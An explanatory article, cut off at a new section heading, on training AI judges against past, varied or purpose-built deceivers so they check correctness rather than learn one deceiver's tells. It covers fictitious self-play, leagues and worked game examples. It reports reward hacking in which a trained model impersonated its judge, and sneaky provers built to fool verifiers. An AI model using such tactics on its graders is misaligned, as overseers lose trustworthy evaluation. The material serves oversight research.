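# Training judges against past, varied and purpose-built deceivers so that they do not specialize in one opponent

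## What is a specialized judge, and which methods are meant to prevent one?

In AI training, a judge is a model that decides whether another model's answer or argument is correct. Papers also call it a verifier, a critic or a reward model. Developers use judges to grade work that no simple program can grade, and training then changes the graded model in whatever way earns higher grades. To make a judge harder to fool, researchers sometimes train it against a deceiver, a model rewarded for getting the judge to accept something false. But a judge trained against only one deceiver can learn to recognize that deceiver's tactics and little else. Several methods, some borrowed from game-playing AI, are meant to prevent this by training the judge against older, more varied or specially built deceivers.

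### What a judge does, and why it needs retraining

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing an arithmetic result with the known one or by running tests on code. But most work has parts that no program can score. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the examples of writing quality, open-ended research and code that must be maintainable as well as pass its tests. People could grade such work, but not quickly enough when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). So a language model acts as the judge. It reads the question and the answer, and its verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

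The model in training learns to do whatever raises the judge's grade, and giving correct answers is only one way to do that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They kept the judge's weights fixed and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's grades kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

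A frozen judge also goes out of date as training changes the model it grades. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the judge learns from the outputs of an early version of the model, then has to grade later outputs unlike anything in its training data. The usual remedy is to sample answers from the newest model, collect fresh labels, retrain the judge and train the model against it again. In the paper's simulations, four such rounds reduced the exploitation of the judge but did not end it. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) similarly reports that wrong verdicts became more common when the verifier stayed frozen while the other model improved, and rarer when both models kept learning.

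### One round of co-training

Co-training means updating the judge and the deceiver against each other, either in turn or together. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that verifiers trained only with cooperative partners were easy to deceive, which is one reason to include a deceiver in training.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, offer a clear example of how the training works. Their judge checks single steps in the solution of a mathematics problem, and an exchange runs like this:

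1. The deceiver receives a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it, aiming for a step that is wrong but looks right.
2. A program compares the new step with the reference solution, using such things as its numbers, its nouns and the order of its operations, and records whether the step is still correct.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, and classifies the step as correct or incorrect.
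4. The judge earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The deceiver earns +1 for a wrong step that the judge accepted, 0 for a wrong step that the judge caught, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

The deceiver scores −1 for a correct step, which is lower than its score for a failed deception, so it cannot play safe by leaving the step alone. The researchers update one player for five gradient steps (small adjustments of its weights) while the other stays frozen, then swap.

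In step 2, the program records the ground-truth label, a reliable indication of whether an answer is correct that is obtained without asking the judge. Training needs this independent label because a judge that supplied its own labels would only learn to agree with itself. Developers therefore have to train judges on questions whose answers they can look up, even though they want judges mainly for questions where they can't.

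### Tells and specialization

A tell is a feature of a deceiver's output that gives the deceiver away but is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Suppose a teacher has one pupil who copies his homework, and he always writes the copied pages in hurried, left-leaning handwriting. The teacher learns to spot the handwriting and catches every copied page that year without reading the answers. If the pupil then starts to type, or a neater classmate starts to copy, the teacher catches nothing. An honest pupil whose writing leans left also gets into trouble.

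A specialized judge relies on the tells of the deceivers it trained against, meaning the habits that give them away, so it fails against other deceivers. The problem doesn't show in its training score, because recognizing tells and checking the deceiver's work produce the same verdicts as long as the opponent stays the same. Researchers can test for specialization with a held-out deceiver, which they keep out of the judge's training and use only for measurement. But if the held-out deceiver is simply better at deceiving, the judge's accuracy may drop for reasons unrelated to tells.

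Better accuracy on new questions can leave open whether a judge has specialized in one debater. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a judge learned to answer questions about a passage it could not see, using arguments for each of two possible answers. The judge and the debater trained together on questions with known answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about arguments and had not just memorized answers. But the test arguments came from the same line of debaters as the training arguments, so the gain could reflect better weighing of evidence, familiarity with one debater's style, or some of each.

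There are also theoretical reasons to worry. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a verifier that is right about new reasoning of the familiar kind from one that stays right when somebody edits a proof in response to its feedback. A verifier can have the first property without the second, and a deceiver in co-training does this sort of editing. Training also does not reliably teach a judge to attend to substance. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small mathematics verifier's measured susceptibility to misleading opening phrases, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, rose from 21.7 to 35 after fine-tuning. The paper mentions stylistic cues as a possible cause. This result shows that extra training can make a judge easier to fool, though it falls well short of showing that the verifier had specialized.

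### "Is this true?" and "Who wrote this?"

Much of the research on co-training concerns models usually called discriminators. They learn from source labels, which record who or what produced an answer, whereas a judge learns from correctness labels, which record whether the answer is true. The best-known discriminators come from image generation, where they learn to tell real pictures from generated ones.

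A tell is valid evidence for a discriminator. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to estimate the probability that an answer comes from a reference collection and not from the generator, the model being improved. That probability is the generator's reward. Length, formatting and word choice all count if they separate the two groups of answers. The hope is that the generator gradually removes the superficial differences, so that the discriminator has only deeper ones left to find.

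This worked on four-digit multiplication. With a sufficiently large discriminator, the generator reached about 95% accuracy without ever receiving a correctness label. The discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate of guessing, because there was less and less difference left to detect. That was a sign of success in that game, but it would be a serious failure for a judge facing a deceiver. The deceiver's answer has to be false, so however well it imitates an honest one, at least one difference remains to be found.

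The same researchers' experiment with grant applications shows the gap between the two labels more clearly. The generator received only the title of a real proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and had to write an abstract for it. Over training, its abstracts came to include preliminary findings, hypotheses based on them and experiments to test those hypotheses. The generator had no research results to draw on, so it invented the findings. Evaluators who held or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw each generated abstract beside the real one, and in 55% of cases they picked the real one as the fake. Source labels reward this sort of writing, but correctness labels would not, if anyone had them for grant abstracts.

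So findings about discriminators apply only partly to judges. They help explain how two models trained together adapt to each other and how old examples affect stability. But a discriminator's reliance on tells is no evidence that a judge would rely on them too, because a discriminator's purpose is to detect tells.

The two kinds of label can coincide by accident. Half of the training examples for the judge of Juneja and colleagues are correct steps from the reference solutions, and half are wrong steps from current and past versions of the deceiver. A judge could score very well on that mixture by working out who wrote each step. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They rewarded one model for writing correct solutions when playing a helpful role and incorrect ones when playing a sneaky role, then trained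 a very small classifier to guess the role from the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier came close to 1 by the end of the first round. A judge trained on such text can match its correctness labels by recognizing a format. In the last round the classifier's score stayed near 0.5, at least with the reward scheme the researchers preferred, so the overlap is not inevitable.

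### Forgetting and weakness

A judge can have a specialization problem without a forgetting problem, or the reverse. A judge forgets when, after training on newer deceivers, it no longer catches one it used to catch. *FORK* (2026) trains a guardrail for AI agents against an evolving attacker. It keeps every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from earlier in training) because practice against the latest opponent alone can reopen old weaknesses.

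Bou and colleagues took a similar precaution in the grant experiment by mixing old generated abstracts into the discriminator's training data. Its accuracy stayed high on the old abstracts, but on the newest ones it repeatedly fell and recovered as the generator found features that worked and the discriminator caught up. The discriminator could still detect earlier strategies but was vulnerable to each new one. Similarly, a judge that recognizes all the tells of twenty deceivers may just be specialized in those twenty.

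A judge can also be too weak to check the substance. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the model it was checking, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. They suspect that so small a model may be unable to verify solutions, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. New opponents would do little to help such a judge, because if it cannot follow the mathematics, it can learn only tells.

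A weak judge and a specialized one can look identical in testing, since both do well on familiar deceivers and badly on new ones. One way to tell them apart is to examine the model's internal activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a small classifier on the activations of judges whose verdicts could be swayed by an answer's length or position. It predicted the human verdict with a score of 0.846. The score was still 0.686 after they removed the influence of such surface features, against 0.507 when they shuffled the labels as a check. Some of these judges therefore had useful information that their verdicts did not reflect. The classifier predicted human preference, which is not the same as truth, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. Still, a judge that has this information seems a much better candidate for training against more varied opponents than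 one that lacks it. A judge that lacks it probably needs to be a larger model.

### Four ways to change the opponents

The simplest method is to keep past checkpoints of the deceiver and train the judge on a mixture of new and old outputs. Training then still penalizes the judge for falling for a trick that the current deceiver no longer uses.

Fictitious self-play trains each player to be a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The method comes from game theory, where the players' average strategies have been proven to approach an equilibrium in certain classes of game.

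A league is a pool of opponents in which some agents have set roles. Exploiters, for example, train only to beat one target or one pool and need not be strong against other opponents. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

A population is a group of deceivers that attack the same judge. Their variety comes from different models, instructions or rewards, not from changes over the course of training. The debate agenda described in Radhakrishnan's update includes a version of this, as it calls for training the judge with "a fixed population of debaters".

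All four methods change which opponents the judge trains against, and they leave its loss function (the quantity that its training minimizes) alone. For a judge $V$ that loss has the general form

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim d(x)}\big[\,\ell\big(V(x,z),\, c(x,z)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $z$ is an answer to it from a writer $d$, whom the training procedure draws from the pool with probabilities $P$. The pool must include honest writers, or the judge could reject every answer. The ground-truth label $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a verdict that disagrees with it. Checkpoints, leagues and the other methods change the pool and the probabilities $P$, but not the penalty $\ell$. So if every deceiver in the pool shares a trait that no honest writer has, recognizing that trait lowers the judge's loss just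 as well as checking the answer.

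## When does a mixture of deceivers make checking the truth pay better than learning tells?

Adding deceivers to the pool helps only if it makes relying on tells less rewarding for the judge than checking the answer. A small hypothetical game, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, shows when that happens.

### A game with two styles

Each lie in the game is written in style A or style B, and each style has its own tell. Honest answers have neither tell. The judge can use only one strategy. Looking for tell A catches every lie in style A and none in style B, and looking for tell B does the reverse. Checking the substance catches 70% of the lies in either style and never rejects an honest answer.

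Suppose a judge trains against one deceiver, who writes in style A. Using style A as a tell catches 100% of the lies and checking the truth catches 70%, so training favours the tell. If the deceiver then switches to style B, the judge catches none of the lies, while a judge that had learned to check would still catch 70%.

A verifier can do well in training just by learning the prover's tell, so Anil and colleagues froze each verifier and then either kept training the prover or searched directly for messages the verifier would accept. In both tests, the old tell could disappear. On two small tasks, verifiers that had trained against a prover that always argued for "yes" were still right in at least 99% of their "yes" verdicts. So one opponent can be enough when the task is easy to check. In the game, too, a check that caught every lie would do as well as the tell from the start.

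Now mix the styles, and let $p$ be the share of lies in style A. Looking for tell A catches a share $p$ of all lies, looking for tell B catches $1-p$, and checking still catches 0.7. Checking wins only if

$$\max(p,\,1-p) < 0.7$$

Checking the truth works better than learning tells only if the more common style makes up less than 70% of the pool. In a pool split 80 to 20, the judge still does best by learning the more common style's tell, even though it misses the other 20%.

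### More styles and a longer memory

A real judge can learn more than one tell. If there are $k$ equally common styles and the judge can learn $m$ tells, memorizing catches $m/k$ of the lies, so checking is better only if $m/k$ is below 0.7. For a judge that can learn three tells, memorizing catches 75% of the lies when there are four styles and 60% when there are five, so checking becomes better at five styles.

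If checking catches a share $s$ of lies instead of 70%, the condition becomes $k > m/s$. The number of styles needed grows in proportion to the number of tells the judge can memorize, and it also grows as the judge gets worse at checking:

| Tells the judge can learn | Styles needed if checking catches 70% | Styles needed if checking catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 |
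| 20 | 29 | 67 |

A bigger judge is probably better both at memorizing tells and at checking the truth. Memorizing more tells would increase the variety of deceivers it needs in training, while checking better would reduce it, so it isn't obvious whether bigger judges need more variety or less.

The styles also have to be about equally common. If five styles make up 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the pool, a judge that learns tells for the three most common styles catches 80% of the lies and has no reason to check. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the combined share of the $m$ most common styles.

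Learning theory has a similar counting result. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) studies data from several environments, which are sources with their own misleading correlations. In its simplest setting, the method needs one more environment than there are dimensions of misleading features. It needs fewer if it uses the differences between classes of examples, but the number still grows with those dimensions.

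### What the game leaves out

A real judge can combine tells with checking. With two equally common styles, a judge that looks for tell A and checks everything else catches 50% + 0.7 × 50% = 85% of lies, compared with 70% for checking alone. So even in a well-mixed pool the judge has no reason to drop its tells, but it does have a reason to learn checking as well, which protects it when a new style turns up. That reason weakens as the tells cover more of the pool. If they already catch 95% of lies, learning to check adds only 3.5 percentage points.

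Training may also leave a judge relying on tells even when checking proofs would score higher, because tells are often easy to pick up and proof checking is not. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can pick it up, and treats both as influences on what the network relies on.

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and notes, but then be unable to solve those in a third. The researchers built a similar artificial dataset, in which every environment had its own easy shortcut and all of them shared a rule that was hard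 to learn. Even with tens of environments, the shortcuts combined into one simple dividing line that classified the training data perfectly. This result counts against the formula $m/k$, because a judge may not need to store its tells one by one.

Only one of the methods compared reached perfect accuracy in new environments. It discarded the parts of each training update on which the environments disagreed. So changing how a judge learns from its pool might help where adding variety to the pool doesn't, at least when each example is labelled with its source.

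Learning speed also matters. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argued that small transformers (the type of network behind language models) switch from memorizing to generalizing because of how fast they learn each, not because they run out of memory. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that learning speed and memory limits both play a role. They trained a small transformer to predict the next item in sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The network could memorize the processes and recognize which one it was seeing, or learn a general method that also worked on new ones.

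With fewer than about 94 processes, the network memorized them. Above an estimated 7,000, it seems to have lacked the capacity to memorize them and kept to the general method. In between, it learned the general method first and then, with enough further training, drifted into memorizing. The lower threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each method. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, and rose tenfold when they gave the network the identity of each process.

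Predicting random sequences is very different from judging arguments, so the specific numbers don't carry over to judges. But if the pattern does, training needs a greater variety of deceivers when they are easy to identify, and a judge that does well on a held-out deceiver halfway through training could do worse by the end.

Variety may not be enough for some problems. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which the varied data contain enough information to identify the true feature, but no reasonably fast algorithm can find it. The result depends on an unproven assumption about computational hardness, and nobody knows whether judging is one of these cases.

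Finally, the game fixes $s$, the success rate of checking, at 70%. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 answer-writing models and found that errors by stronger models were harder to catch. Strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, while weak ones contradict themselves. So as a deceiver improves, $s$ falls, and a pool that was once varied enough to favor checking may no longer be.

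### Tells in an actual prover-verifier game

The most direct evidence about tells in a judge's training comes from a 2024 appendix by Kirchner and colleagues. They trained a small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, starting with a fresh classifier for every 400 steps of the prover's training and using a small set with equal numbers of each kind. The classifier's score fell from almost 1 late in the first round to about 0.5 in the last round.

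The score, called ROC AUC, is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen sneaky solution as more likely to be sneaky than a randomly chosen helpful one. Over the same rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

The tells persisted under another reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution suited its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and a fixed penalty of −2 if it did not. A sneaky prover could avoid the penalty with any incorrect solution, whatever its style. The researchers preferred a reward that gave −1 to any solution the verifier rated below the average for its batch, whether or not it suited the role, so the prover had to be convincing from the start.

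With the fixed penalty, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't start rising until round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and was under little training pressure to learn about correctness.

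This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two rewards, which differ in more than how easy they make it to tell the roles apart. The researchers had also tuned the verifier's training mixture for the preferred reward, which may be why the alternative did worse. The experiment did not vary the tells while keeping everything else fixed.

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the tells are gone, either, only that one very small classifier couldn't find them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a text. On text from four models without chat training, a classifier built on an older text model was right 69.8% of the time, and one built on a newer model was right 87.3% of the time. A judge larger than Kirchner's classifier might likewise find tells that the classifier missed.

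### Deceivers who share a tell count as one

In the game, $k$ is the number of distinct styles. Ten deceivers with the same tell count as one, because the judge can catch them all by learning that tell.

Some deceivers differ too little to count as separate opponents for a judge. For example, sampling more randomly from one deceiver produces new answers but hardly changes the opponent. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. For four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. When one model wrote all the text and only the method of choosing each next word changed, the classifier could hardly tell the methods apart, with accuracy on pairs of methods ranging from 50% to 59.6%.

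Asking for a different style may not help much either. When Sun and colleagues told four chat-trained models to keep their answers short, accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Banning lists, bold type and other formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

But deceivers that are easy to tell apart can still share a trait that no honest writer has, and a judge could learn that trait instead of checking the truth. Research on detectors of generated images is useful here, even though those detectors are meant to rely on tells, because whether two generators share a tell depends on the generators and matters just as much to a judge.

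A generator retrained from scratch may have the same tells. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images by competing with a discriminator. For a simple type of GAN, a detector trained on one generator also recognized others that had been trained independently. For the more capable StyleGAN2, the detector had to train on several generators to do this, and the researchers used 15 in their later experiments.

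Training on more generators of the same kind can even make a detector worse at catching other kinds. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), adding more types of GAN to a detector's training improved its results on GANs but sharply lowered them on diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. *Community Forensics* (2024) found that gains could level off when all the added generators were of one type. A training set with several types of generator did about as well as a single-type set with more than twice as many images.

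The number of examples still matters. *So-Fake* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one or two generators did far worse than one trained on many, but more images also helped when the mix of generators stayed the same. For text, *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) kept the training set at 12,000 examples while raising the number of model families from two to five. On text from an unseen family, its detector's lead over the best rival grew from 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The paper attributes this to variety, not volume. The growing lead shows that its method made better use of variety than the rival did, but not how much variety helped detectors in general.

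And some detectors get nothing from it. When the researchers behind *Veritas* (2025) moved to more varied training data, one detector's accuracy on their benchmark rose from 58.7% to 73.1%, while two detectors designed for faked faces got worse. So it would be a mistake to assume that a judge will improve because somebody has added deceivers to its pool, even if they really are different. (How to measure the useful variety in a pool is a question for a later section.)

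### Honest answers must vary too

In the game so far, honest answers have had no style. Suppose instead that they all share one, style H. The judge can then accept style H and reject everything else. This rule catches every lie and accepts every honest answer, however many other styles the deceivers use.

Checking can also be more accurate than learning tells against a single deceiver, if honest writers sometimes use the deceiver's style. Suppose half the answers are lies, all in style A, and a share $q$ of the honest answers are also in style A. Rejecting everything in style A gives the right verdict on $1 - q/2$ of all answers. Checking gets 70% of the lies and all of the honest answers right, or 85% of all answers, so it is more accurate when $q$ exceeds 30%. Getting honest writers to imitate one deceiver may be easier than finding five deceivers, but it protects the judge only if they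 imitate the tells that the judge would have used.

A verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers can still learn to recognize which role wrote an answer instead of checking whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues balanced the correct and incorrect solutions from each earlier round, but most of the correct ones came from the helpful role, so their verifier could have done this.

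It is better for each writer to supply both right and wrong answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this to some extent. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its honest role, the second model must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. The final system got 56.9% of test problems right, so over two-fifths of the honest role's outputs were wrong, and an honest style was only weak evidence of a correct answer. However, the reward discouraged the honest role from making wrong solutions convincing, which could create a new tell.

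There is less evidence on how much it helps to vary the honest examples. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) trained detectors on between 2 and 16 categories of image and found that more categories helped, with diminishing returns. But the categories of real and fake images increased together, so the result can't show which increase helped.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 20,904 examples of mathematical proofs labeled for correctness. They varied the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proof and the instructions it received. Of the 19 combinations used to generate proofs for competition problems, 18 produced both correct and incorrect proofs, so recognizing the writer would not be enough to tell whether a proof was correct. But the training set also contained 3,688 reference solutions from competitions,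 all correct, so a judge could safely accept anything that read like one of them.

Cutting the variety of the training data lowered the judge's accuracy on new proofs. The smallest version scored 76.8% with the full set, 74.1% with fewer writing models, 72.9% with fewer problem sources and 69.9% with less varied instructions. The last figure is below the 71.6% it scored before this training. But each cut also removed more than half of the examples, and the researchers report no comparison with an equally small but varied set. The smaller amount of data can't easily explain the whole pattern, since cutting the writing models removed more data than cutting the sources and did less harm. With 238 test proofs, however, that 1.2-point difference could be chance.

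The judge's improvement also depended partly on how the proofs were written. On the original test proofs, it gained 5.2 percentage points over the untrained model. When the researchers rewrote the proofs in other styles, the gain fell to 3.3 points for a textbook style, 2.5 for a research article and 1.5 for a mathematics forum.

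## What does fictitious self-play guarantee, and does the guarantee reach a neural judge?

A judge gets more reward from checking claims than from learning deceivers' tells only if it faces enough styles of deception in the right proportions. Fictitious play finds those proportions automatically. George W. Brown proposed it at the RAND Corporation around 1950 as a way to compute solutions to games, and several methods for training AI agents against past opponents build on it.

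### The update rule and Robinson's theorem

In every round of fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. For a judge and a deceiver, let $M(j,d)$ be the share of deceiver $d$'s lies that judge $j$ catches. After $t$ rounds, the next judge and the next deceiver are

$$j_{t+1}\in\arg\max_j \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t} M(j,d_s),\qquad d_{t+1}\in\arg\min_d \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t} M(j_s,d)$$

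The new judge is the one that would have caught the most lies from all past deceivers, and the new deceiver is the one that past judges would have caught least often. Neither player tries to predict the other's next move.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Finite means that each player has a limited list of strategies, and zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss. In the judge's case the theorem is

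$$\min_d \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t} M(j_s,d)\;\to\; v,\qquad \max_j \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t} M(j,d_s)\;\to\; v$$

Here $v$ is the value of the game, the highest catch rate that a judge can secure whatever the deceiver does. Suppose a developer keeps every judge from every round and picks one at random for each new answer. The left-hand expression is the share of lies caught when a deceiver knows the whole collection, but not which judge it will face, and chooses the style that suits it best. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to the average of all the judges so far, not to the latest one.

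The order of the updates doesn't matter much. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns, while most later work has them move at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and in her numerical examples taking turns seemed to converge faster. Updating the judge and then the deceiver during co-training therefore doesn't in itself prevent convergence.

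### Twelve rounds of the two-style game

The value of the two-style game is 70%. Checking guarantees the judge 70% against either style, and no judge can do better against a deceiver that uses each style for between 30% and 70% of its lies.

Suppose the first deceiver writes in style A, the first judge looks for tell A, and both players then move at the same time. A player with two equally good choices keeps its current one. The last two columns show the share of lies caught when the deceiver picks whichever style the judge catches less often.

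| Round | Style of the lies | Judge's strategy | Worst case, latest judge | Worst case, average of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Look for A | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | B | Look for A | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | B | Check | 70% | 23% |
| 4 | B | Check | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | B | Look for B | 0% | 48% |
| 6 | B | Look for B | 0% | 57% |
| 7 | B | Look for B | 0% | 49% |
| 8 | A | Look for B | 0% | 43% |
| 9 | A | Look for B | 0% | 38% |
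| 10 | A | Check | 70% | 41% |
| 11 | A | Check | 70% | 44% |
| 12 | A | Check | 70% | 46% |

The judge learns to check in round 3 and stops checking in round 5. By then three of the four past lies were in style B, so looking for tell B would have caught 75% of them, while checking would have caught only 70%. In rounds 8 and 9 the deceiver uses style A again, and the judge catches none of its lies.

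The judge keeps going back to looking for a tell. While it checks, the deceiver has no reason to leave the style that past judges looked for less often, so that style's share climbs. Once the share passes 70%, looking for that style's tell becomes a better choice than checking. The judge does this for seven rounds starting in round 22 and for eight starting in round 65. These returns become rarer, and the average judge's worst case rises to 63% in round 65 and 66% in round 167, on its way to 70%. But if someone stopped training in round 65 and deployed the latest judge, it would catch no lies in style A.

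The latest judge is sometimes the better choice. In round 12 its worst case is 70%, against 46% for the average. If a test could identify a judge that checks, a developer could deploy that one. The test would need lies in both styles, though, and with real judges nobody has a full list of the styles.

The deceiver's mixture doesn't settle either. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games in which one player has a range of equally good mixtures. His main example has the same structure as the two-style game, with 25% in place of the 30% of lies that get past a checking judge. If every mixture in the range uses all the player's options, and the player starts outside the range, the average of its past play can never converge to a single mixture, however the players break ties. So in the two-style game, the share of style A keeps swinging between about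 30% and 70%.

Averaging the judges also helps only if they trained against the deceiver's average strategy. In ordinary co-training, each player responds only to the opponent's latest strategy. The deceiver uses one style until the judge learns to look for it, then switches to the other, and the judge follows. Against a single style, looking for the tell always works better than checking, so no judge learns to check. The average of those judges catches 50% of lies, and more rounds won't improve it.

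### How fast the average improves

Researchers measure progress by the gap between the two expressions in Robinson's theorem, which is zero at an equilibrium. Her proof implies that if one player has $m$ strategies and the other has $n$, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. For the two-style game, this bound shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes at most about eight times as many rounds. With ten strategies on each side, it shrinks as $t^{-1/18}$, and halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds.

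In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, which would mean four times as many rounds to halve the error. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$. In their game both players choose one of $n$ options and the first player wins if the choices match, which is the same as a style game with $n$ styles and a judge that can't check at all.

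Their example needs someone to break every tie in the most harmful way, but the conjecture also fails without this. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten strategies per player in which the rate is $t^{-1/3}$ and no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proves that no single polynomial rate holds for every game. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies per player and a rate of $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first step. At $k=8$, each player has 76 strategies, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

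These games were built to converge slowly, and typical ones may converge much faster. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated games with random payoffs and broke ties at random, the results suggested a rate close to Karlin's. Still, each round for a neural judge is a full training run of two models. Kirchner and colleagues evaluated their verifiers over five rounds, and after five rounds of the two-style game the average judge's worst case is 48%. We should not expect to learn much about round five from a theorem about the limit of infinitely many rounds.

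### From payoff tables to trained networks

Brown's original fictitious play needs a table of payoffs for every pair of strategies. Even poker is too big for such a table, because a strategy is a complete plan for every hand. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) replaced the table with machine learning in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponents' average play, then supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) to imitate the average of its own past play.

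The method relies on an earlier extension of the theory that allows approximate best responses, as long as the error shrinks to zero over time. Heinrich and colleagues give a reason to think this is feasible, which is that after many rounds one more opponent hardly changes the average, so the last best response is still nearly the best. A response within $\epsilon$ of the best before an update of size $\alpha$ is within $\epsilon + \alpha(R-\epsilon)$ of the best afterwards, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs. An agent can therefore continue from its last response with a limited amount of further training.

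Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, implemented fictitious self-play with neural networks and called the method neural fictitious self-play. Each agent has two networks. One learns a best response from a memory of recent games. The other, the average-policy network, learns to imitate all the best responses the agent has played. In their experiments on Leduc poker, a small poker game with a six-card deck, agents followed the average-policy network 90% of the time and the best response 10% of the time. This let them face opponents who played close to their average policies while still producing new best responses to imitate.

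The agents approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker when their memory of their own past play was a random sample of everything so far, but not when it kept only recent play. The researchers also tried averaging after the fact. They trained agents with DQN, a standard method in which each agent plays only its latest strategy, and had a separate network record the average. That average did not approach an equilibrium either. As in the two-style game, the agents have to train against something like the average for their own average to be any good, so averaging the saved judges may not rescue an ordinary co-training run.

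In full-sized Limit Texas Hold'em, the average policy improved fairly steadily against a strong poker program called SmooCT and ended up losing about 50 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. The latest best response was erratic, with results mostly between a loss of 50 thousandths and breaking even, so it often did better than the average policy and sometimes only matched it. But SmooCT did not adapt to exploit the latest best response, and the argument for using the average policy applies to opponents that do adapt.

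For a judge, the same design would mean training one network to catch the past deceivers and a second to reproduce the verdicts of all the first network's past versions. The developer would deploy the second, but would have to keep its output as a probability rather than round it to the majority verdict. Suppose there are three styles of lying, the judge can't check the claims, and a third of past judges looked for each style's tell. Drawing a past judge at random would catch a third of all lies, but following the majority would catch none, because only a third of past judges would reject any given lie.

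### A growing pool with a solved mixture

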